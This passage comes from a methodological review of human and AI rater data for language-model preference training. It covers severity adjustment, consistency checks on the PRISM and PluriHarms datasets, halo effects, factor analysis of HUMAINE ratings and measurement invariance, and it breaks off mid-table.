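Removing severity can leave large differences between raters. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to 17 language models' ratings of the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the residuals, the differences between the ratings and the fitted models' predictions, had a correlation of only 0.09. When they used only the three human experts and the larger language models, the correlation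 between quality estimates rose to 0.69, while the correlation between residuals stayed at 0.09. People and language models therefore tended to give unexpected ratings in different cases. Fitting the models separately is less of a problem here than in the OpenAI reanalysis, because shifting or stretching one scale doesn't change a correlation.

### Adjusting predictions to each rater

Most raters in preference datasets judge only a few answers, which makes it hard to estimate their habits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with this by combining each rater's own data with the average for everyone. The method starts from a reward model and predicts each rater's scores with a straight line:

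predicted score = slope × reward + offset

A lenient rater has a high offset, and one who spreads scores widely has a steep slope. Raj estimates both from the rater's earlier scores, then moves each estimate toward the average for all raters. This is called shrinkage, and the weight on the rater's own estimate is:

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

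This is the same ratio as reliability in classical test theory. Suppose raters' true offsets have a variance of 100, and one rater's offset appears to be 20 points below average. If that figure comes from four scores and has an error variance of 100, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 10 points below average. With 36 scores, the error variance falls to about 11, the weight rises to 0.9, and the estimate becomes 18 points below average.

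Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. Fitting a single line for everyone gave a root-mean-square prediction error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each person without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the error with a single line. Adjusting only the offsets achieved most of this improvement, reducing the error by 7.46%. The raters' age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences between them, so a developer couldn't replace the individual adjustments with ones for demographic groups.

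The method needs at least five scores from a rater to improve on the single line, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls raters with unusual habits and few scores too far toward the average, and Raj warns that such people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. On one dataset of ordered preference ratings, a formula that had forecast the gains accurately elsewhere predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The errors more than doubled with reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B and trained to predict coherence.

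PEBS adjusts the reward model's scores along a rising line for each rater, which keeps answers in the same order and leaves best-of-N sampling unchanged. The higher-scored answer therefore matched the rater's choice in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the adjustment. The adjustment did make the predicted probabilities of raters' choices more accurate on average, though the typical pair hardly changed. This gain must come from the slopes, because an offset cancels when one person compares two answers. Raj instead attributes it to raters with unusual offsets.

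PEBS also relies on the reward model instead of requiring raters to score the same answers. PRISM's participants held their own conversations and mostly scored different answers, so when someone gives high scores, PEBS uses the reward model to determine whether the answers were good or the person was lenient. If the reward model underrates answers about cooking, for instance, someone who asks mostly about cooking will look more lenient than they are.

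### Biases that every rater shares

All these methods find a rater's habits by comparing the rater with other raters or with a reward model trained on raters' choices, so they can't detect a bias that every rater shares. If all raters are equally harsh toward every answer, this does little harm because it only shifts the zero point of the scale. A shared preference for one kind of answer is more serious because it can change the ranking. Suppose answer A has quality 1 and answer B has quality 0, but every rater judges B as if it were 1.5 logits better because it is longer. The many-facet model will estimate B's quality at 1.5 and rank it above A, and it will fit the ratings just as well as if B really were better.

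The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark ratings to correct for a whole panel that may be too harsh or too lenient. These ratings could also reveal a panel's shared preference for long answers, but only if the people who set the benchmarks don't have the same preference.

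## Testing whether a rater has a stable preference

Adjusting scores for severity only makes sense if the rater had a judgment to adjust. A rater with no view of an answer still has to choose a label, and that label looks like any other. Political scientists and psychologists encountered this problem decades before anyone trained a language model on people's choices. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on that research to test two datasets of ratings.

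### Unstable answers in surveys and experiments

The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, the correlation between one interview and the next was low. The most revealing results came from a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If opinions had been changing slowly, answers given four years apart should have matched less well than answers given two years apart, but they matched about as well. In a 1964 essay, Converse proposed that a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered as if at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

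People with real opinions can still give unstable answers. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could cause much of this instability. Answers to single personality questions can also change while the underlying trait stays stable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people gave exactly the same answer to only 58% of personality questions when retested two weeks later, but their overall trait scores had a correlation of 0.88.

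Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but later put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Random error would have produced reversals in both directions, but these mostly went one way, probably because people think about their chances when they choose and about dollar amounts when they name a price.

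Wording can matter as much as the type of question. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain option. The two certain options are the same, because saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die.

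Ghafouri and colleagues would discard a label that reflects a non-attitude, or give it less weight, because it contains no information about what the rater values. If the rater constructs a preference while answering, the label contains some information, so they would improve the question instead.

### Four checks

The simplest check is to repeat an item later, as in the three-day retest. This can reveal random answers, although the result also depends on whether raters remember their first answer or have changed their minds.

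Developers can also show the same two answers with their positions swapped. This catches raters who always pick the answer on the left:

| How the rater chooses | Agreement when the order stays the same | Agreement when the answers swap sides |
|---|---|---|
| By a stable preference | 100% | 100% |
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Always the left answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

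Rewording an item shows whether the rater responds to its meaning or to particular words. Some raters would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same, so this check needs items repeated word for word as a comparison. If raters contradict themselves on 30% of repeated items and 32% of reworded ones, the new wording has made little difference.

Finally, developers can compare a rater's ratings of related items. A rater who wants assistants to respect users' choices should favor responses that do so in advice about both diet and money. If the ratings on the two topics are unrelated, the rater may have no settled view, or may see a difference between the cases that the developers missed.

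A rater can still pass every check while consistently favoring longer responses, as in the table's last row, or applying an unusual but fixed idea of what "helpful" means.

### Identical answers with different scores

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, though it was not designed to test consistency. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. Participants first scored answers from up to four models. For the rest of the conversation they scored two answers at a time, both from the model they had rated highest.

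Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but this figure probably comes from a different comparison. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the scores differ by at least 15 points in 54.9% of them. The appendix lists 14,576 large gaps even among pairs with a perfect similarity score, but they found only 65 when they required the answers themselves to be identical. The rest are almost certainly different answers to the same prompt. Scoring different answers differently isn't inconsistent, so the 56.4% figure is not good evidence that typical raters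 contradict themselves.

About half of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved answers that were not quite identical, so Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed their analysis to 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Another four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt. The remaining pair reflected a real but unsettled opinion.

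Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 pairs because their scores were far apart so, as the researchers acknowledge, the percentages describe only large inconsistencies. Kirk and colleagues had already checked how consistently the same person scored identical answers, without selecting for large gaps. They found 44 cases, coincidentally the same number, with a median gap of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people scored the same answer, their scores differed by 35.4 points on average. Nearly all of the same-person duplicates appeared together on one screen, so they measure how precisely people use the slider, not whether their opinions last.

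Most of the pairs of ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues classified probably came from one screen too, although they describe each pair as coming from different occasions. Few people would type "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled," one of the prompts, to the same model in two separate conversations. But PRISM regularly showed two answers from one model side by side, and these would sometimes have been identical. The greeting with three scores probably does include ratings from different occasions, because no screen showed three answers from the same model.

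Giving very different scores to two identical answers on one screen is odd, but it doesn't show that the rater's preference changed over time. The rater may have read only one of the answers, or felt obliged to pick a winner. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would also record if it started in the middle.

The classes themselves depend on how the researchers read the content. They called a pair a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score over another, and a constructed preference if they could see reasonable grounds for both scores. The results follow the subject matter closely:

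| Content of the prompt | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they used the type of content to assign the categories, so a strong association between the two was likely from the start. The method also makes it hard to find the non-attitudes that Converse described. His respondents seemed to have no opinion on political questions where they could plausibly have had one, and this method would class their answers as constructed preferences. The results therefore don't support the paper's broader claim that missing preferences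 are a particular problem for value judgments, and only four of the 44 pairs concerned ethics or politics.

### Similar requests with different wording

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants judged requests to an AI system, not its answers, so their ratings are not preferences between responses.

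Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings and judged three to be equivalent. For these three pairs, 16.7% of the rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. The most extreme rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

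The share of ratings with gaps of more than 30 points varied widely among the three pairs. It was 24.2% for the reactor prompts, 22.2% for two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, and only 5.0% for two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Nearly everyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmless, so their ratings had little room to differ.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the decisions are debatable. In one of the security prompts, the user says they want to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while in the other, the user asks for detailed steps and gives no such assurance. In a different pair, about household objects that people use to injure themselves, the researcher treated a similar assurance as a real difference that should lower the harm rating. By the same rule, a careful rater could score the two security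 prompts differently.

The averages help separate random error from a shared reaction to wording. The two security prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so increases and decreases in individual raters' scores nearly cancelled out. This looks more like random error, or raters disagreeing about which wording is worse. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that many raters reacted to the wording in the same way. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so nobody can tell how many of the large gaps would have occurred with unchanged wording.

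In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic description of animal abuse. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. The paper's headline inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 35.7%, includes every gap of at least 15 points in all seven pairs, even those in the expected direction, so some sensible distinctions are counted as inconsistencies.

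Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 participants, in which about 13% (about two people) gave clearly different scores to equivalent items.

### Whether consistent raters are harsher

The most consequential claim in the paper is that inconsistency pushes safety judgments in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

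inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored prompts on the same theme alike. Most raters averaged below 1. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. According to the abstract, removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

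Scores within a theme should vary, because Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from mild to severe, but that variation counts as inconsistency. Suppose one person gives 90 to all five prompts about children and 30 to all five about money. Their ratio is 0, which counts as perfect consistency. Another person gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to the prompts in each theme, according to how serious each request is. This person may well be the more careful rater, but their ratio is slightly above 1, which counts as worse than random.

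This could also explain why "consistent" raters seem harsher. Someone who treats any mention of children as serious gives high scores even to mild prompts on that theme. This raises their average and makes their scores within the theme more alike, so harshness and consistency are correlated even if every rater has stable opinions.

A ceiling effect is another possible explanation, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. The ratio partly corrects for this by comparing each rater with themselves. If someone's scores span only half the range, both variances shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But a ceiling at 100 compresses scores unevenly. A harsh rater may give 100 to every prompt on the most dangerous themes, for a ratio of 0, while their scores on milder themes still vary enough to push the ratio above 1. The overall effect could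 be in either direction. A simulation with raters who differ only in harshness would show how much of the correlation the ceiling explains, but the appendices don't include one.

The appendices show that the headline figures overstate the effect of removing raters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% appears to add these together, although the second figure comes from removing the consistent raters. The published 13.19 points is the difference between the halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

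Some verdicts would probably change whichever raters were removed, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. A better test would compare the consistent half with random halves. Adjusting for rater severity first, as the many-facet Rasch model does, would also help. If the verdicts no longer changed after that adjustment, the two halves would differ mainly in how harshly they use the scale, and there would be no need to discard anyone's ratings.

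Age, education, politics, psychological traits and experience of online abuse explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to identify inconsistent raters in advance and would have to measure consistency directly.

### Inattention, better models and cost

Inattention could explain why some raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks, and because it depends on content and wording. But they give no separate figures for the raters who passed. The pattern by content doesn't rule out inattention either, since most of the large gaps in PRISM involved greetings and simple facts, where raters have the least reason to concentrate. Whether inattention is the cause may not matter much to a developer if the only remedy is to discard the label, but it matters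 more if better pay or shorter sessions would fix the problem.

A more serious objection from statisticians is that item response models can already estimate each rater's severity and consistency, and that developers could add terms for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different failures need different remedies, and that random error can't explain why inconsistent raters are more lenient. The second reply is weak, because severity terms exist to handle differences in leniency, and the ratio may not measure inconsistency anyway. The first is stronger, because a model can reduce the weight of an unstable label but can't identify when a developer should rewrite a confusing question. Estimating instability also requires repeated or reworded items, which most preference datasets lack.

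Repeating items to check a rater's consistency adds little to the cost of collecting ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people each give 2,000 ratings at $0.50 per rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Reworded items cost more because someone has to write them and check that the meaning hasn't changed. A full study, with retests after a week or two and interviews about how raters reach their decisions, would add at least 50%.

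But their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too low for judging individuals. If a rater agrees with themselves on 68% of 20 repeated comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 88%, so the rater could be clicking at random or have fairly stable preferences. With the 100 repeats in the cost example, the interval narrows to about 59% to 77%.

The simple version of the test can also include an "unsure" button. Survey researchers have found that the distribution of answers changes substantially when people can say "I don't know". Many labeling tasks force a choice, so a rater with no preference cannot report that.

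Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labels produces a better reward model, so it is still unclear how much developers would gain from doing so.

### Changes in the rater's state

Showing a rater the same item twice can miss an influence that is present both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could change what raters reward. For example, a rater who has spent the day reading violent material might come to favor warm, reassuring answers.

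In one model, the reward of an answer depends on the rater's state as well as on the text, and the recorded preference is an average over the states in which raters worked. Suppose raters choose the more comforting answer 50% of the time when rested and 70% when distressed, and half the labels come from distressed raters. The comforting answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. Agreement between raters won't reveal the shift either if everyone on the team is under the same strain.

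So far this is a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, and much less concerns people who compare a chat assistant's answers. The two groups could overlap if contractors move workers between tasks. Public datasets often record when a rater gave a label, but rarely what else the rater had seen that day or how long they had been working. A company with its own raters could test the idea more directly by showing them the same pairs at randomly chosen points in a shift.

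### Ratings, rankings and beliefs about the model

The form of the question can change a rater's answer within minutes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models at once. The first was a standard Llama model. The second was further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also adapted to the individual participant's ratings. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions. Participants didn't know which model was which.

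After each set of conversations, participants ranked the four models and rated each from 0 to 100. The same model came first in the ranking and the ratings only 68.8% of the time. Participants also said how much they would pay for each model, and the one they would pay most for was the one they rated highest 72.3% of the time. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favorite much less often, in about 30–39% of cases. But people may write more to a model because it misunderstood them, so their behavior isn't necessarily a better measure of preference than their stated choices.

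Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants systematically favored one kind of bet when choosing and another when naming prices. In *PRISM-X*, by contrast, rankings, ratings and bids all put the four models in the same order overall. Most of the conflicts between these measures therefore look like random error among models that people found similarly good, although the overall results could hide a systematic conflict over a particular quality, such as tone.

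The study also suggests that preference labels may be related to raters' beliefs about a model. Participants saw one answer from each model and said which they preferred and which felt most personalized to them, naming the same answer 79.4% of the time. Yet the two models with no information about the individual user both felt more personalized than the one given the user's description in its instructions. People may have assumed that an answer they liked was personalized, or believing it was personalized may have made them like it more. To find out whether beliefs about a model's abilities change labels, researchers would have to vary those beliefs, for instance by telling half the raters that an answer came from a more capable model.

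General principles appear more stable than judgments of particular answers. When participants in *PRISM-X* reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may simply agree with their own words, and 46.8% chose to edit the text. In the original study, the qualities people called important beforehand were only weakly related to the ones they later credited for their choices. A rater can therefore hold the same principles for years without applying them consistently to particular answers.

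## Whether raters judge one quality, and the same one

A rater who gives the same verdict every time may still be judging a different quality from the one the developer asked about. Developers often ask for separate scores for accuracy, usefulness and style, which makes sense only if raters can tell these qualities apart. Raters also have to mean the same thing by each term, or scores with the same name will measure different qualities.

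### One cause behind several ratings

Suppose people rate chat answers for accuracy, completeness, tone and layout, and answers that score well on one scale tend to score well on the others. Factor analysis tests whether a single unobserved cause, called a factor, could explain this. A rating's loading is the strength of the factor's effect on it. With only one factor, the loading equals the correlation between the factor and the rating, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains. If the ratings have nothing else in common, then:

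correlation between two ratings = loading of one × loading of the other

Suppose accuracy, completeness, tone and layout have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. Accuracy and completeness then correlate at 0.72 and tone and layout at 0.42, and the product of these two correlations is 0.30. Pairing accuracy with tone and completeness with layout gives the same product (0.63 × 0.48), as does the third possible pairing. A single factor always makes the three products equal, apart from sampling error, so clearly unequal products in real data would be evidence against it. If accuracy and completeness correlated at 0.7, tone and layout also at 0.7, and every other pair at 0.3, the products would be 0.49, 0.09 and 0.09. Explaining those correlations would need two factors, perhaps content and presentation.

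The analysis can show that one factor is enough to explain the ratings, but not what that factor is. *FineD-Eval* (2022) examines a dataset in which five people rated each chatbot conversation on 11 qualities. The correlations between qualities ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. The qualities may be correlated because good conversations really are good in most respects, or because raters form an overall opinion and let it guide every score.

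### Halo effects and the trait-by-method table

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall opinion influences every score. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike also found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought was unreasonably high.

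But perhaps the brighter cadets really were fitter. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argued that common sense can't settle such questions. Every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it, so researchers need to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations.

One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. The children rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The test was unreliable, but correcting for random error with Spearman's formula raises the same-trait correlations only to about 0.18 to 0.28.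 A child's courtesy rating therefore predicted the child's honesty rating much better than it predicted the child's courtesy score on the test.

A developer could build a similar table for chat answers from these nine measures:

| | Factuality | Usefulness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | How often raters pick the answer as more factual | How often they pick it as more useful | How often they pick it as better written |
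| Rating | Average score for factuality | Average score for usefulness | Average score for style |
| Behavior | Share of claims that people leave unchanged after checking them | How often people complete a task with the answer | How much of the wording people keep when free to rewrite it |

The next table gives invented correlations that would support the validity of all nine measures. F, U and S stand for factuality, usefulness and style. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between two measures of the same quality.

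| | Choice F | Choice U | Choice S | Rating F | Rating U | Rating S | Behavior F | Behavior U | Behavior S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice F | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| Choice U | 0.48 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
| Choice S | 0.29 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| Rating F | **0.64** | 0.32 | 0.13 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Rating U | 0.32 | **0.64** | 0.19 | 0.48 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Rating S | 0.13 | 0.19 | **0.64** | 0.29 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | |
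| Behavior F | **0.64** | 0.32 | 0.13 | **0.64** | 0.32 | 0.13 | (0.80) | | |
| Behavior U | 0.32 | **0.64** | 0.19 | 0.32 | **0.64** | 0.19 | 0.48 | (0.80) | |
| Behavior S | 0.13 | 0.19 | **0.64** | 0.13 | 0.19 | **0.64** | 0.29 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four features:

1. Different measures of the same quality correlate well (0.64 here). This is convergent validity.
2. They correlate better than measures that share neither quality nor method (0.13 to 0.32).
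3. They also correlate better than measures of different qualities by the same method (0.29 to 0.48).
4. The qualities are related in the same way throughout the table. Here, factuality is always closer to usefulness than to style.

Everything after convergent validity concerns discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different qualities really do differ.

Now suppose choices and ratings mostly reflect a general impression. Those six measures might all correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.8, whatever quality each is supposed to measure, but only weakly with behavior. A developer who checked only whether factuality ratings matched factuality choices would see a correlation of 0.8 and be reassured. But a rater's general impression can affect both choices and ratings, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. Behavior is a better check, as long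 as the general impression doesn't affect it too. For example, liking an answer may lead people to keep its wording, but it doesn't affect whether a program runs.

Testing only for convergent validity, meaning whether two measures of the same trait correlate, can give too favorable a result. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three of Campbell and Fiske's tests to language models playing people with assigned personalities. In 99% of 360 cases, two measures of the same trait had a correlation clearly above zero, but only 68% passed all three tests.

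### Thirty ratings of chat assistants

HUMAINE is a public ranking of language models based on people's comparisons. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe the pilot study they used to choose its questions. The 514 participants were representative of the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up on a job application, with a different language model for each task. They gave 30 ratings of the experience, on qualities such as comprehensiveness, tone, transparency and cultural awareness.

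Petrova and colleagues expected to find five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. But some of these factors were indistinguishable. Task effectiveness and reasoning had an estimated correlation of 1.006. The estimate can exceed 1 because factor analysis, like Spearman's correction, adjusts for random error.

They settled on four scales and reported high internal consistency for each, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which extends KR-20 to ratings with more than two levels. Alpha was highest, at 0.969, for eight ratings of task performance and reasoning, and lowest, at 0.893, for six ratings of communication style. With eight ratings, an alpha of 0.969 implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between pairs of ratings.

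A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one quality. Suppose four ratings of accuracy correlate with each other at 0.8, four ratings of tone do the same, and accuracy and tone are unrelated. Alpha for all eight is still 0.81, because it depends on the average correlation and the number of ratings.

The pilot also gives little support for four separate scales. Petrova and colleagues concluded that effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness seemed to form one closely related construct, with trust and safety somewhat more distinct, yet they gave adaptiveness its own scale. They don't report how strongly the four final scales correlate. They also adjusted the ratings statistically to represent the whole country, but don't say whether the factor analysis used the original or adjusted ratings. If it used the adjusted ratings, that could have inflated the correlations, because the adjustment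 smooths out individual differences.

### A real quality or a general impression

Several of the ratings may have moved together because they share a cause in the models. A model that misunderstands a request will probably reason badly about it, fail to complete the task and adapt poorly to follow-up questions. More capable models tend to do better at all three. In that case, raters who gave all three the same score would be right.

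But raters' expectations can also raise or lower several ratings together. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each complete three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, participants read a page that described their model accurately, as a more advanced model, or as a less advanced one. Those told that the model was more advanced initially rated it higher than those told it was less advanced, for usefulness and ease of use (4.21 against 3.96 out of 5) and for intelligence (5.46 against 4.79 out of 7). The gap narrowed after they had used the model but didn't close.

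The description didn't affect the quality of participants' finished work, which depended on the model's real capability. Changes in their opinions were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not to how good the work was. This experiment shows that something other than performance can raise different ratings at once, but not how much of the correlation in HUMAINE's pilot arose this way.

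Raters may also fall back on a general impression because they don't notice the quality in question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how lay people and trained annotators judged emotional-support replies. A majority of lay raters saw a certain form of endorsement of the user in only 60% of the cases where both trained annotators did. Lay ratings of helpfulness didn't necessarily reflect differences in such behavior either.

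Rater leniency is another possible cause, since someone who scores everything generously raises all 30 ratings. Each participant in HUMAINE's pilot rated six models, so an analyst could remove most of this effect by subtracting each person's average from their ratings. Petrova and colleagues don't report doing so.

Researchers could separate a halo effect from a real common quality by inserting one factual error into an answer and changing nothing else. Accuracy ratings should fall. If tone ratings also fell, raters would be judging tone by their general impression of the answer, since the tone hadn't changed.

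Researchers can look for halo in existing data by checking the residuals of a many-facet Rasch model, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) does for AI judges of student essays. If a judge often gives an essay unexpectedly high marks for both grammar and argument, the judge may be marking on general impression. But the model can't detect a halo, or any other bias, that all raters share.

HUMAINE's main study provides some evidence that a general impression doesn't decide every judgment. Participants compared two models on the pilot's four qualities and chose an overall winner, with a tie allowed on every question. They called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time overall. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner but called a tie on trust. A strong halo would have led them to pick the same winner on trust. A general impression may still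 have influenced the other 35% of trust judgments, or raters may resist a halo more easily when they can call a tie.

### The reasons raters give

Raters' explanations offer another way to see whether they distinguish between qualities. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected over 40,000 preference comparisons for the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and they justified each choice in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained words associated with each of five qualities. In an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, the justifications were more than twice as long on average:

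| Quality | Mentioned in HelpSteer3 | Mentioned in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% | 66.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 17.1% |

The HelpSteer3 figures add up to 156%, so the average justification mentioned about 1.6 of the five qualities. Raters evidently had more to report than which answer was better, and they mentioned correctness more often for science and mathematics questions (62.4%) than for general ones (49.4%).

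These percentages don't show how often each quality decided the choice. Raters mentioned every quality more often in HelpSteer2, probably because they had more room to do so. A rater can also choose on a general impression and look for a reason afterward. The instructions listed the qualities in order of priority, which suggested to raters which reasons to look for.

They also defined helpfulness as "Overall Quality", which takes every other scale into account. A rater who follows this instruction has to give an inaccurate answer a lower helpfulness score. A correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is therefore partly a result of the instruction, and treating it as a discovery about what people value would be a mistake.

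*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 unexplained choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. GPT-4o named clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Accuracy may have come up less often than in HelpSteer3 because the questions and users were different, or because a language model can't tell what a voter noticed. Fifty other people who saw some of the comparisons endorsed the inferred reason more than 70% of the time, but they were also guessing at the voters' motives.

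### When groups read the question differently

Even if every rater distinguishes between qualities, they may not attach the same names to them. Measurement invariance is the condition that a question relates to the construct in the same way in every group of raters. For ratings, psychologists usually describe that relation with a straight line:

rating = intercept + loading × quality + error

*Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* sets out the standard tests, each stricter than the last:

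- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same factors in each group.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too.

Suppose younger and older raters both add 1 point to their score when an answer's quality rises by 1, but younger raters start from 4 and older raters from 3. The two groups have the same loading, which is the number of points added per unit of quality, but different intercepts, which are the starting scores. Older raters' lower average then doesn't show that they think less of the answers. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples and found similar loadings but different intercepts on its scales, so differences between the two samples' averages should be interpreted with caution.

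An intercept, like severity, cancels out when a rater compares two answers. The more serious danger for preference labels is that the question has different loadings in each group or measures a different quality.

Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single question. It occurs when people in different groups answer the question differently even though they are equal on the construct it is supposed to measure. Suppose someone newly diagnosed with diabetes asks an assistant what will happen next. Answer A explains the tests and treatments in detail but is cold. Answer B has fewer facts but is reassuring. Two groups of raters agree that A is more informative, by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that B is more supportive, by 2 points. Both groups also give information and support equal weight, so both prefer B overall by half a point. But group 1 reads "helpful"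 as "informative" and group 2 reads it as "supportive". The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts these choices:

| Question | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A |
|---|---|---|
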